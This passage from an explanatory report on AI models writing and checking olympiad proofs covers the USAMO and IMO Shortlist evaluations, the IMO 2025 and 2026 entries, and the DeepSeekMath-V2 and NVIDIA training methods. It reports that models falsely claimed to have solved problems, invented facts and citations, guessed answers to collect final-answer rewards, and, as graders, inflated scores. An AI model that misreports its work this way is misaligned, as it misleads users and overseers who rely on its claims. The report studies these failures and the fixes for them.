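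Human contestants who fail usually know that they haven't solved the problem, but the models consistently claimed that they had. Petrov and colleagues thought this made the models' proofs unsafe to use without expert checking.

### The same result on older problems

Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *Brains vs. Bytes*. They used 455 problems from the 2009 to 2023 IMO Shortlists, the lists of candidate problems for each year's IMO. Seven evaluators, who all had either won national-level medals or had relevant doctoral training, judged the proofs and recorded whether the final answer was correct when a problem asked for one.

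| Model | Fully correct proofs | Right final answers, where asked | Right answers with a correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8% | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 3.3% | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| o1 | 1.9% | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0% | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 0% | 35.0% | 0% |

On a final-answer benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 would have scored 63.2% on these problems without a single correct proof among its right answers.

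The samples were probably much smaller than 455 problems, though, because no whole number out of 455 comes to 3.8% or 1.9%. DeepSeek-R1's results match 4 correct, 7 partly correct and 93 incorrect proofs out of 104, and o1's final-answer figures match 8 right answers out of 26, one of them with a correct proof. With samples this small, the differences between models mean little, but all the models scored close to zero. The problems and their solutions had also been online for years, so contamination should have raised the scores if it had any effect.

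Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate the typical failure with a problem about functions for which

f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y)

for all real x and y. The model tries f(x) = kx, sees that it works and stops. But the task is to find all such functions, so a proof must also show that there are no others. Among the six kinds of fallacy that the evaluators recorded, invented facts were the most common in four of the five models. Next came methods proposed without any justification, often after a phrase such as "It is easy to show that".

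### Why training on final answers could cause this

Both teams suspected that the way developers trained reasoning models caused the failures. In the usual method, a model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the solutions whose answers match. One common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each solution relative to the others for the same problem.

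A program that grades only the final answer does not check the argument. A model that tests a few small cases and guesses "all even numbers" gets the same reward as one that proves it, and an invented theorem is not penalized if the answer is right. Admitting failure or leaving the answer box empty earns nothing, while even a poor guess sometimes earns a reward, so a model might learn to box an answer every time.

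Hsu, of OpenAI, later told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models had been very good at tasks that are easy to verify, such as problems with a single correct number.

The explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it by training otherwise identical models with different rewards. Petrov and colleagues suspected that the invented citations had another cause. Gemini may have trained with internet access and made up sources when it couldn't search. Mahdavi and colleagues found that guessing and proof by example were more common on problems with a final answer, as the explanation would predict. Invented facts were more common on problems without one. This may be partly because geometry problems, where invented facts were also more common, often ask contestants to prove a statement rather than find a number.

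### Models as graders

Petrov and colleagues also checked whether models could replace the human judges. They gave o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the grading scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked proof. These are the resulting totals out of 42:

| Proofs by | Human judges | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 |
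| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 |

The machine graders inflated some scores about twentyfold. Scaling the marks down would not have fixed this, because the inflation was uneven and hid most of the differences in quality between proofs. o3-mini gave its own proofs almost the same total as Gemini's, which had earned more than ten times as much from the human judges, and it ranked QwQ first. Petrov and colleagues thought QwQ gained marks because its attempts were simpler and easier to follow, while Grok 3 and Flash Thinking lost marks because theirs were disorganised.

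Mahdavi and colleagues set an easier task, in which models only had to label a solution correct or incorrect. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 48% of the correct solutions and 43% of the wrong ones, while o1 accepted 31% and 39%. When the models saw one of each and had to choose the correct one, they succeeded between 46% and 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The correct solutions came from a web forum and the wrong ones from models, so the difference in style may have misled the models judging them, but each wrong solution contained an obvious fallacy. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that much later models were still too lenient.

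### What people concluded

Petrov and colleagues concluded that current language models were inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning, and suggested that training methods like GRPO might be insufficient where logical precision matters. Mahdavi and colleagues described language models as incapable of verifying solutions. This also mattered for training, because a common plan was to have one model write solutions and another judge them.

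Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, cared less about the scores, since many professional mathematicians also find USAMO problems hard. They were alarmed that the models never answered "I give up". They contrasted this with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which in their view could fail to find a proof but could not produce a false one. They were nearly right, but Duan and colleagues later found an unproved assumption in one of AlphaGeometry's proofs.

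One AI researcher accused the team of faking its results and posted a model's proof of Problem 2 as evidence, but Davis and Marcus found that this proof was invalid too. An economist objected that better prompts might have raised the scores. Davis and Marcus took this objection more seriously, but replied that somebody should demonstrate it and that students don't need encouragement to think hard. They also doubted that prompting would get a model to report that it couldn't solve a problem.

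Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a different view of the same results, citing its author's March assessment that models such as o3-mini already had much of the "raw material" for many of the USAMO problems and needed only minor improvements.

### Which conclusions held

The claims about the tested models have held up well. Two teams using different problems and judges found nearly the same thing, and public models were still weak that summer. Marcus noted in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that none of those independently tested on IMO 2025 scored high enough for a bronze medal.

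The doubts about what the methods could achieve became outdated much sooner, and Epoch AI's March forecast proved more accurate. DeepSeek's update raised R1's USAMO score from 2.0 to 12.6 in about two months. Also in May, according to Epoch AI, Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved a medium-hard problem from the same USAMO. In July, the two gold-medal models each solved five IMO problems without a logical gap.

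Evidence also contradicted the claim that models couldn't check proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collected over 5,000 model-written proofs with human verdicts and used them to train a small model as a judge. The model's verdicts were right 88.1% of the time, while pairs of human judges agreed on 90.4% of proofs. Judging a proof correct or incorrect is easier than marking it out of 7, but the model did far better than chance.

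The team trained that judge with GRPO, the method that several of the same researchers had doubted. GRPO determines how a model learns from the rewards its developers choose. The early failures are therefore better evidence against rewarding only final answers than against reinforcement learning in general. Even the case against rewarding only final answers isn't settled, since OpenAI and Google didn't publish full accounts of how they trained their gold-medal models.

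Models also differed a lot in how often their correct final answers came with correct proofs. When Dekoninck and colleagues required both, o3's score fell by almost 30%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by only 8%.

There is less evidence on whether models learned to give up. An OpenAI researcher claimed that the company's IMO model recognised that it didn't have the right answer to Problem 6. Epoch AI found this plausible, but the model was unreleased, so outsiders could not check the claim.

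## July 2025: models solve five of six IMO problems

The 2025 IMO took place on 15 and 16 July, and by 28 July four companies had announced results on its six problems. Language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote English proofs for Problems 1 to 5 and each scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Harmonic's system solved the same five problems in Lean, and ByteDance's Lean prover earned 30 points. Nobody announced a solution to Problem 6.

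| Entry | Announced | Language | Time | Result | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, experimental model | 19 July | English | two 4.5-hour sessions | 35 | former medallists hired by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini Deep Think | 21 July | English | within the 4.5-hour limit | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| ByteDance, Seed-Prover | 23 July | Lean | three days | 30 | Lean, with a score confirmed by the IMO |
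| Harmonic, Aristotle | 28 July | Lean | not published | five proofs | Lean |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public version | July | English | not published | about 13 | MathArena |

The last row comes from MathArena, the project in which Balunovic and colleagues test models on new contests.

### The two gold-medal scores

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes Google's entry, an unreleased version of Gemini Deep Think. The model worked directly from the official problem statements, without Lean or a human translator. IMO coordinators marked its proofs by the same criteria they use for contestants. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the 35 points and said graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. The IMO's review covered only the answers, not the model or how Google had run it.

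OpenAI arranged its own marking. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown say they gave the model the problems after the contestants had finished. They then hired former IMO medallists from outside the company to mark the proofs. Three of them read each proof and had to agree on whether it was correct.

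OpenAI published the proofs exactly as the model wrote them, in a clipped style that Wei called "a little atrocious". Part of the argument for Problem 3 reads "impossible. So cannot. So indeed". The team considered asking ChatGPT to tidy up the proofs but decided that posting the originals was more transparent.

After both companies published their answers, one reader, commenting under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, went through those to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and thought they would most likely all get full marks. OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 made no progress for a while, but the reader believed it contained a valid proof.

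### What the companies disclosed about their methods

Both companies trained their models with reinforcement learning, gave them a lot of time to think, and ran several lines of reasoning in parallel. Luong and Lockhart explain that Deep Think can explore several possible solutions at once and combine them before it answers. Google trained this version further on theorem-proving data and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. It also gave the model "access to a curated corpus" of good solutions. That wording does not make clear whether the model could consult the corpus during the test.

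OpenAI's team stressed progress on "hard-to-verify tasks", those where no program can check an answer by comparing it with the correct one. Brown said that the model reasoned for hours and that a multi-agent system handled the parallel work, but he declined to describe the techniques. Jiang (2025), in *openai claiming gold medal results*, shared the company's announcement on the Lean forum, where Junyan Xu collected further statements from Brown. In these, Brown said that OpenAI had trained the model on high-quality mathematical data it had collected for the purpose, but that the model had no tools and could not look up documents during the test.

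Neither company published the amount of computing, the number of parallel attempts or the exact prompts. Google didn't publish its hints either.

These gaps matter for OpenAI's claim that the model was general and not built for the IMO. In the discussion *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), Andy Jiang objected that general techniques can still produce a specialized model. AlphaGo Zero learned by a fairly general method, but the resulting program only played Go. Jiang was willing to believe OpenAI if it published a paper on its methods, but without one the claim rests on the company's word.

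### ByteDance and Harmonic

ByteDance Seed (2025) took part at the IMO's invitation, working from Lean statements that people had written. A separate geometry program solved Problem 2 in two seconds. Problem 5 took less than a day. Problems 3 and 4 took three days each, and their proofs were about 2,000 and 4,000 lines long.

Seed-Prover earned 2 points on Problem 1 because it had found a correct construction but no full proof when the three days ended. It completed the proof after four more days of searching, too late to count. The full 7 points would have raised its total to 35. As with AlphaProof in 2024, the medal depends on ignoring the contest's time limit. Only the solution to Problem 2 was certainly found within that limit, though the solution to Problem 5 may have been too.

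*Aristotle* (2025) reports that people at Harmonic translated only the problem statements into Lean. The system formalized its own lemmas and continued training during the test. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, noted that all five non-geometry problems ask contestants to determine something, so it matters whether people or AI found the answers. Harmonic used a separate language model with basic programming tools to find them, then gave the Lean prover statements that included the proposed answers.

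When Meiburg shared Harmonic's proofs on the Lean forum (Meiburg, 2025, *Harmonic*), Myers asked whether the prover had worked in "easy mode". Harmonic's chief executive replied that the prover received only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. That seems fair, since software still found the answers, but Harmonic didn't explain how that software worked.

The same discussion raised a problem with the proofs of Problems 3 and 4. They used a Lean command called `native_decide`, which runs a calculation as compiled code and trusts the result without having Lean's small, carefully tested core check it. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reviewed each use by hand and found them correct. Most were tiny calculations, such as the one in Problem 3, which confirms that 8 contains three factors of 2. The mathematics is therefore not in much doubt. But Myers argued that a proof that needs a human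 reviewer is an informal solution, not a formally verified one. These proofs also would not count under the three-axiom rule that MerLean-Prover follows on PutnamBench.

Harmonic and ByteDance had also written their own Lean statements. Myers had published a set that all entrants could share and had warned that anyone who avoided a common version would deserve criticism, because different translations of the same problem may not be equally hard to prove.

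### Public models on the same paper

Publicly available models did far worse. *AI for Mathematics* (Gadgil, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among them in MathArena's test, with 31%. That is about 13 points, and a bronze medal required 19.

Epoch AI explains that MathArena collected four answers to each problem. To produce each answer, the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament. MathArena's team said this procedure improved the scores significantly.

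Accounts differ on whether any public model fully solved a problem. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl writes that none of five public models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a completely correct solution. Epoch AI says Gemini solved Problem 3 in at least one of its four answers and earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5. Epoch AI's account is more specific and probably right. MathArena described the faults in the answers to Problems 4 and 5 as relatively minor and expected models to improve soon.

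Google later released a variation of its gold-medal model to the public. According to Epoch AI, Google reported that this version scored 61% on the same problems, compared with 83% for the original. A score of 61% is roughly 26 points, enough for bronze. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) presents a scaffold meant to bring existing models up to gold, but Epoch AI cautioned in August that nobody had independently verified such a claim for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

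### Why five problems meant exactly gold

Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates olympiad problems on the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". Epoch AI combined his ratings with a ten-point scale that also covers easier contests.

| Problem | Subject | MOHS | Ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 8 |
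| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 8 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 7 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 7 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 9 |

An IMO paper usually has two hard problems. The 2025 paper had one very hard problem, rated 50 for difficulty, and five rated 25 or lower. Since 2000, only one other IMO has had five problems rated that low, and only two others have had a problem rated 50.

In 2025 the best students could solve the first five problems, but very few could get much further, and the gold medal cutoff was 35 points. A model that could solve only problems rated up to 25 in difficulty would score 35 and get the same medal as a much stronger model that could solve problems rated up to 45.

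A different set of problems could easily have changed the medal. Epoch AI tested the public version of Deep Think ten times on each of two 2024 IMO problems, Problem 5 (MOHS 35) and Problem 6 (MOHS 40), and it failed every time. A model that solved only the other four would have scored 28, one point below gold that year. The version that won gold in 2025 was stronger, so it might have done better.

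Epoch AI concluded that the contest had revealed little about new abilities, because most of the solved problems give way to obvious steps. Problem 3 concerns functions f from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers for which

f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a)

for every a and b. The task is to find the smallest c such that f(n) is never more than cn. It is natural to try b = a. Then f(a) divides aᵃ − f(a)^f(a), and since it obviously divides the second term, it must divide aᵃ. Trying prime numbers next shows that, apart from the simple case f(n) = n, every value of f is a power of 2. A little more work gives c = 4. Both companies' models followed this route, as people do.

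Problem 1 went less smoothly. It involves a triangle of grid points with n points along each side, and n lines that together pass through every point. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle, and contestants must find how many of the lines can be sunny. The key step is proving that when n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side.

The triangle's edge has 3n − 3 points. A line that doesn't run along a side meets the edge at no more than two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n. That is too few when n is above 3, so at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, and repeating this reduces every larger case to n = 3.

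Chen's solution makes the reduction in one sentence, while the gold-medal models wrote paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributed to their poor spatial intuition. Chen rates the problem the easiest on the exam, but no public model solved it, and it was the last of the five that ByteDance's system proved. As in 2024, how hard people found a problem only roughly predicted whether models could solve it.

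There is also some evidence that the results were informative. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or 6. Two models solved Problem 3. That problem was unusually easy for its position, which explains much of the forecast's error, but the same forecast also expected the best language model to solve about three problems, and the best solved five.

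Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability. Each model submitted one answer per problem, and its five solutions had no logical gaps. The models that Petrov and colleagues tested in March had claimed to solve nearly every problem, but almost none of their proofs were valid.

### Problem 6

The last problem is to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and each column.

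The obvious plan is to leave a diagonal uncovered. On a 4 × 4 grid, this takes six tiles. Three squares lie just above the diagonal, and any rectangle containing two of them would also cover a square on the diagonal, so each needs its own tile. The three squares just below the diagonal need three more. On the full grid, the same plan takes 2 × 2024 = 4048 tiles.

Moving the gaps does better. Here is a 4 × 4 grid with five tiles, where each letter is a tile and each dot is an uncovered square:

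```
A . B B
A E E .
. E E D
C C . D
```

The four outer tiles surround a square tile like the arms of a pinwheel. On the full grid, a larger version of this pattern uses 44 rows of 44 square tiles, each 45 × 45, and another 176 tiles around the edges. The minimum is therefore 1936 + 176 = 2112 tiles, a little over half the first guess.

Finding the pattern earns very little credit by itself. The proof must show that none of the 2025 × 2024 × … × 1 possible arrangements of the gaps allows fewer than 2112 tiles. Epoch AI thought the problem demanded creativity, abstraction and a long argument together. It inferred that no language model had even found the right number, since MathArena's grading scheme gave a point for a construction with 2112 tiles and no model received partial credit.

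Hsu said OpenAI had used a lot of compute on Problem 6 and that the model eventually returned "No answer". Wei doubted he could have solved it himself, even with months to think and a big hint. He thought models were better at problems that need many small steps, whereas hard combinatorics often needs a leap of insight. The 2024 results fit that explanation, because AlphaProof solved the hardest algebra problem that year but neither of the two combinatorics problems.

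### Were the marks official?

OpenAI hired the people who graded its proofs, and they did not have the IMO's confidential grading schemes. This is a fair objection to calling the score official, but a weaker reason to doubt the score itself, because the proofs are public and there is little to dispute about partial credit when a proof is complete.

Even the marking of Google's solutions drew criticism. Chen (2025), a coordinator at both contests, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that students' marks come from a process called coordination, with a grading scheme set before the exam. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that AI company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to judge scripts on the spot. Normally, coordinators would consult team leaders and one another to keep the marks consistent.

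Dolinar's confirmation answers much of this for the 35 points, at least on whether the proofs were correct. The coordinator's complaint that no formal rules governed the companies' participation is harder to answer. Students' marks are published even when they score zero, but a company with a bad result could say nothing. The announced scores may therefore overstate how well AI systems in general did at the contest.

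### The timing of OpenAI's announcement

OpenAI announced its result at about 6 pm Australian time on Saturday 19 July, soon after the awards ceremony. Google waited until Monday. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the IMO's board had originally asked AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received recognition. Participants in Asher's thread understood this to mean waiting about a week. Kevin Buzzard called it "quite distasteful" that OpenAI had announced while others were holding back.

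In a reply quoted by the developer Simon Willison, Brown said that OpenAI had spoken to a board member, who asked it to wait until after the ceremony. Brown said OpenAI did so and nobody asked for a longer delay. Brown also said that the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier to offer a Lean version of the contest. OpenAI declined because it was working in ordinary language, and, according to Brown, nobody offered it an English version.

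Both accounts can be true, since companies working with the IMO may have agreed to terms that OpenAI never saw, though OpenAI could have asked. Myers later thanked Harmonic for waiting and said one reason for the delay is that much of the IMO community is travelling home in the days after the contest and can't respond to journalists.

### Computing power and the choice of best attempt

The time limit of four and a half hours does not limit computing, because a company can run thousands of chips at once. None of the four said how much computing it had used. David Michael Roberts, a mathematician in Asher's thread, wanted to know the energy bill. According to Riehl, Dolinar said the IMO could not validate how much computing the companies had used, whether people had been involved, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

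Terence Tao, a Fields medallist and former IMO gold medallist, explained the difficulty by imagining changes to the students' contest. A team leader might give the students several days per problem, let all six work together, or submit only the best of their six scripts. Students who would normally miss bronze might then win gold. Tao declined to comment on any result whose testing method the company had not disclosed in advance.

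Riehl made a similar point about "best-of-n", in which a model writes n solutions and submits the one it judges strongest. Extra attempts can greatly raise a score, as they did for the Lean provers.

A model that generates many proofs still has to recognise a correct one. MathArena gave public models 32 solutions to choose from, and the best model scored 13 points, so selection on that scale doesn't by itself explain a score of 35. It is reasonable to count selection as part of a model's ability if the model does it without human help, but not if people chose the proofs. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that people did, although Wei checked the proofs himself before the medallists marked them. Outsiders can't verify what happened at either company.

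Before the contest, Epoch AI defended AlphaProof's long running times much as Hubert and colleagues later did. The same defence also applies to the heavy computing used in 2025. It is a good reason to take the five proofs seriously, but not to equate the models with students.

### Contest problems and research

Several mathematicians also doubted that the medals meant much for their own work. Willison (2025) quotes Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, who called a gold medal "obviously immensely impressive" but noted that contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on a problem, while good research takes months or years. Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own IMO gold medal, he could not have helped any of the research mathematicians there.

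OpenAI's team largely agreed. Wei estimated that a research breakthrough takes about 1,500 hours of work, a thousand times as long as an IMO problem. Brown said a Stanford professor had emailed him after each new reasoning model to ask whether it could solve a particular research problem. The gold-medal model couldn't, but for the first time the output included an acknowledgment of this.

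## How models were trained to write and check proofs

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a score for each of the model's outputs. AlphaProof's reward came from Lean, and the reasoning models of early 2025 were mostly rewarded for matching an answer key. Neither method can check a proof written in ordinary English. OpenAI and Google had evidently found another method by July 2025, but they didn't publish it.

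In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of its method in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). It trained a model to mark proofs, then used those marks as the reward in training a model to write proofs.

### Training a model to mark proofs

The team collected 17,503 contest problems from an online forum, and an earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them. Its first drafts tended to be short and full of errors, so the team had it revise them several times. Mathematicians then marked a sample of the proofs on a three-point scale:

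- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a serious gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists the faults it finds and gives a mark. If the experts gave the proof a mark of s and the verifier gives s′, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided its output follows the required format. Giving 0.5 to a perfect proof therefore earns half the maximum reward.

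With this reward, the verifier can give a flawed proof the right mark but cite faults that don't exist, and still receive the full reward. Its criticisms would then be useless to a model trying to repair the proof. To prevent this, the experts also scored a set of the verifier's critiques, and the team trained a meta-verifier on those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the faults in a critique exist and whether they justify the proof's mark. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.

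The critiques' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that gave those quality scores had also supplied part of the training reward, so the true improvement may be smaller.

### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

The simplest way to train a prover would be to use the verifier's mark as its reward. Shao and colleagues wanted the prover to check its own work as well, and found that it did this badly. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore required a self-assessment after each proof and made it part of the reward:

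R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z), where R_Z = R_score × R_meta.

- R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.
- R_Y is the verifier's mark for the proof.
- R_score is 1 minus the difference between the prover's mark for its own proof and the verifier's mark.
- R_meta is the meta-verification score for the self-assessment.

The table shows the reward in six cases, assuming the correct layout and an R_meta of 1.

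| Verifier's mark | Prover's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike an answer key, this formula rewards a model for admitting failure. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the prover labels it worthless, and nothing if it claims success. This directly addresses the behaviour that alarmed Davis and Marcus in the spring, when models never gave up on a problem. Better proofs still earn more than honest labels alone, and a prover that finds and repairs the faults in a half-correct proof raises its reward from 0.62 to 1.

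### Feeding harder proofs back to the verifier

As the prover improved, its errors became subtler and the verifier began to miss them. Having experts mark thousands of new proofs would have been slow, so the team automated the marking in three steps.

1. The verifier writes many independent critiques of the same proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the model makes several meta-verification checks. The critique counts only if most of the checks uphold it.
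3. If enough upheld critiques agree on the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If no reported fault survives, it gets a 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Automatic marking relies on two observations: rereading a proof may catch an error that the first reading missed, and confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it. In the last two rounds of training, automatic marks replaced human ones entirely, and the team says the automatic marks agreed well with expert judgment. But if the model missed a fault on every reading, the process would give that proof a 1 and train the next verifier to accept it.

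In each round, DeepSeek trained the model first as a verifier and then as a prover, so the final model could do both. DeepSeek changed the reward but kept GRPO, the training algorithm that Petrov and colleagues had suspected was insufficient for rigorous proof.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's results

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues added a large search. The model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight critiques, and wrote a new version from each pair. The search continued until a proof passed all 64 critiques or the search reached 16 rounds.

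Mathematicians graded the model's best proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four and earned partial credit on another, enough for gold. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. All three contests took place months before the model's release, so contamination could have raised its scores. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its own proof.

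### Draft, check and revise

A model can also check its own proofs without any special training. In July 2025, days after the IMO, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang released the scaffold described in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. It first ran on the public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and consists of a loop of prompts:

1. The model drafts a solution. The prompt says that a correct answer with flawed reasoning counts as a failure, and that partial results are better than a guess.
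2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. With a different prompt, the same model acts as a verifier and writes a bug report. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the claim may be true but needs a better proof.
4. An optional review removes false alarms from the report.
5. The model revises the solution, and the process returns to step 3.
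6. The program accepts a solution that passes five checks in a row, and rejects one whose serious faults persist.

Part of the benefit comes from giving the model more reasoning tokens (word fragments). Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 per request, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. Each later step allowed up to 32,768 more.

The paper reports that with this scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. It gives the success rate as about 85.7%, though five out of six is 83.3%. When MathArena let the same models choose the best of 32 solutions, they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. The early Gemini runs included hints to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2, but later runs succeeded without the hints by using more computation.

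The paper's evidence for those five solutions is the proofs themselves, not independent marks. But MathArena independently tested the scaffold on the 2025 IMC, a contest for university students held after the code was public. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% by itself and 94.5% with the scaffold, which would have moved it from 92nd to 3rd among 434 contestants. This is the best evidence that checking and revising can greatly improve a model's results without changing the model.

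The scaffold didn't help with Problem 6 of the IMO, the tiling problem whose answer is 2112. Gemini found the obvious arrangement with 4048 tiles and tried to prove that no arrangement uses fewer. The attempted proof relied on the false assumption that each tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares. Repeated checking can expose a false step like this, but the model still has to find a better arrangement.

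### NVIDIA's recipe for IMO 2026

NVIDIA's entry combined proof training with a similar loop. It officially scored 30 points at IMO 2026, one above the gold cutoff. Moshkov and colleagues trained two specialist models from Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters.

They made one by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another company's model, generated the 414,890 examples. Most were examples of checking, with 236,360 assessments of proofs and 52,016 assessments of assessments. The rest were 58,543 first attempts at proofs and 67,971 revisions.

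They trained the other specialist by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the original model had solved in one to three of four attempts. The reward was largely the same as DeepSeek's, but it left out the self-assessment term, which had a weight of 0.24. A system can therefore reach gold level without that term, at least when separate models check the proofs.

During the contest, the original model and the two specialists each wrote 128 proofs per problem, using eight prompts that suggested different strategies. Each specialist then judged every proof eight times, and the program accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments. If none passed, the three models wrote 192 revisions of up to 16 promising proofs. The search could run for up to eight rounds.

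| Problem | Official points | GPU-hours to submitted proof | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 613 | 1,246 |

The four full-mark proofs were ready within 76 minutes and the other two submitted proofs within 100. The rest of the 4.5 hours brought no improvement. The team let the search on Problem 6 continue after the deadline, and after more than eight hours it produced a better proof. Independent mathematicians, who didn't have the official marking scheme, gave it 4 points. The result on Problem 3, the stick problem, didn't improve.

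The team's own judges overestimated the total score by about two points. All of the excess came from Problems 3 and 6, where both NVIDIA's models and a jury of models from three other companies gave too much credit. Because both groups made the same error, adding more judges like them would not have corrected it.

### What 64 attempts are worth

A verifier's mistakes limit how much a system can gain from repeated attempts. Suppose a model writes a correct proof 5% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one correct proof in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, and a perfect verifier would always find a correct proof if there was one.

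Now suppose the verifier accepts a fraction a of the correct proofs and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the system submits the first proof it accepts. On each attempt, the chance of an accepted correct proof is 0.05a and the chance of an accepted wrong one is 0.95f. The chance that the submitted proof is correct is therefore

0.05a / (0.05a + 0.95f),

and extra attempts don't change it. They only make it more likely that the system has something to submit.

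Moshkov and colleagues measured these rates on 300 proofs, using the jury's marks as the standard. Their panel of two specialists was strict, accepting 18.7% of the correct proofs and 1.1% of the wrong ones. The original Nemotron model, with eight judgments per proof, accepted 77.2% of the correct proofs and 31.6% of the wrong ones. The table applies both pairs of rates to the example. A case with no accepted proof counts as a failure.

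| Attempts | Perfect verifier | Strict panel | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| 16 | 56% | 13% | 11% |
| 64 | 96% | 34% | 11% |
| 256 | over 99% | 47% | 11% |

With the lenient verifier, the 240 attempts after the first 16 achieve nothing, because the search has usually already stopped at a wrong proof. The strict panel does better in the long run, even though it rejects more than four-fifths of the correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues chose strictness because the search can continue after a false rejection but ends with a false acceptance.

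The 300 proofs were unusually hard to judge, so these percentages are illustrative. Revision helps a lot here because it raises the 5% instead of just trying again with the same chance of success. In the team's own trial on 30 problems, 23 of the 25 accepted proofs got full marks from the jury. But a real verifier's errors are not independent. One of the other two proofs was worthless, yet the three Nemotron models had given it full marks in all 24 judgments.

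### How well models check proofs

Ordinary models have become much better at checking proofs. The models that Mahdavi and colleagues tested in early 2025 did little better than chance, so their checks would have added little to a loop of drafting, checking and revising.

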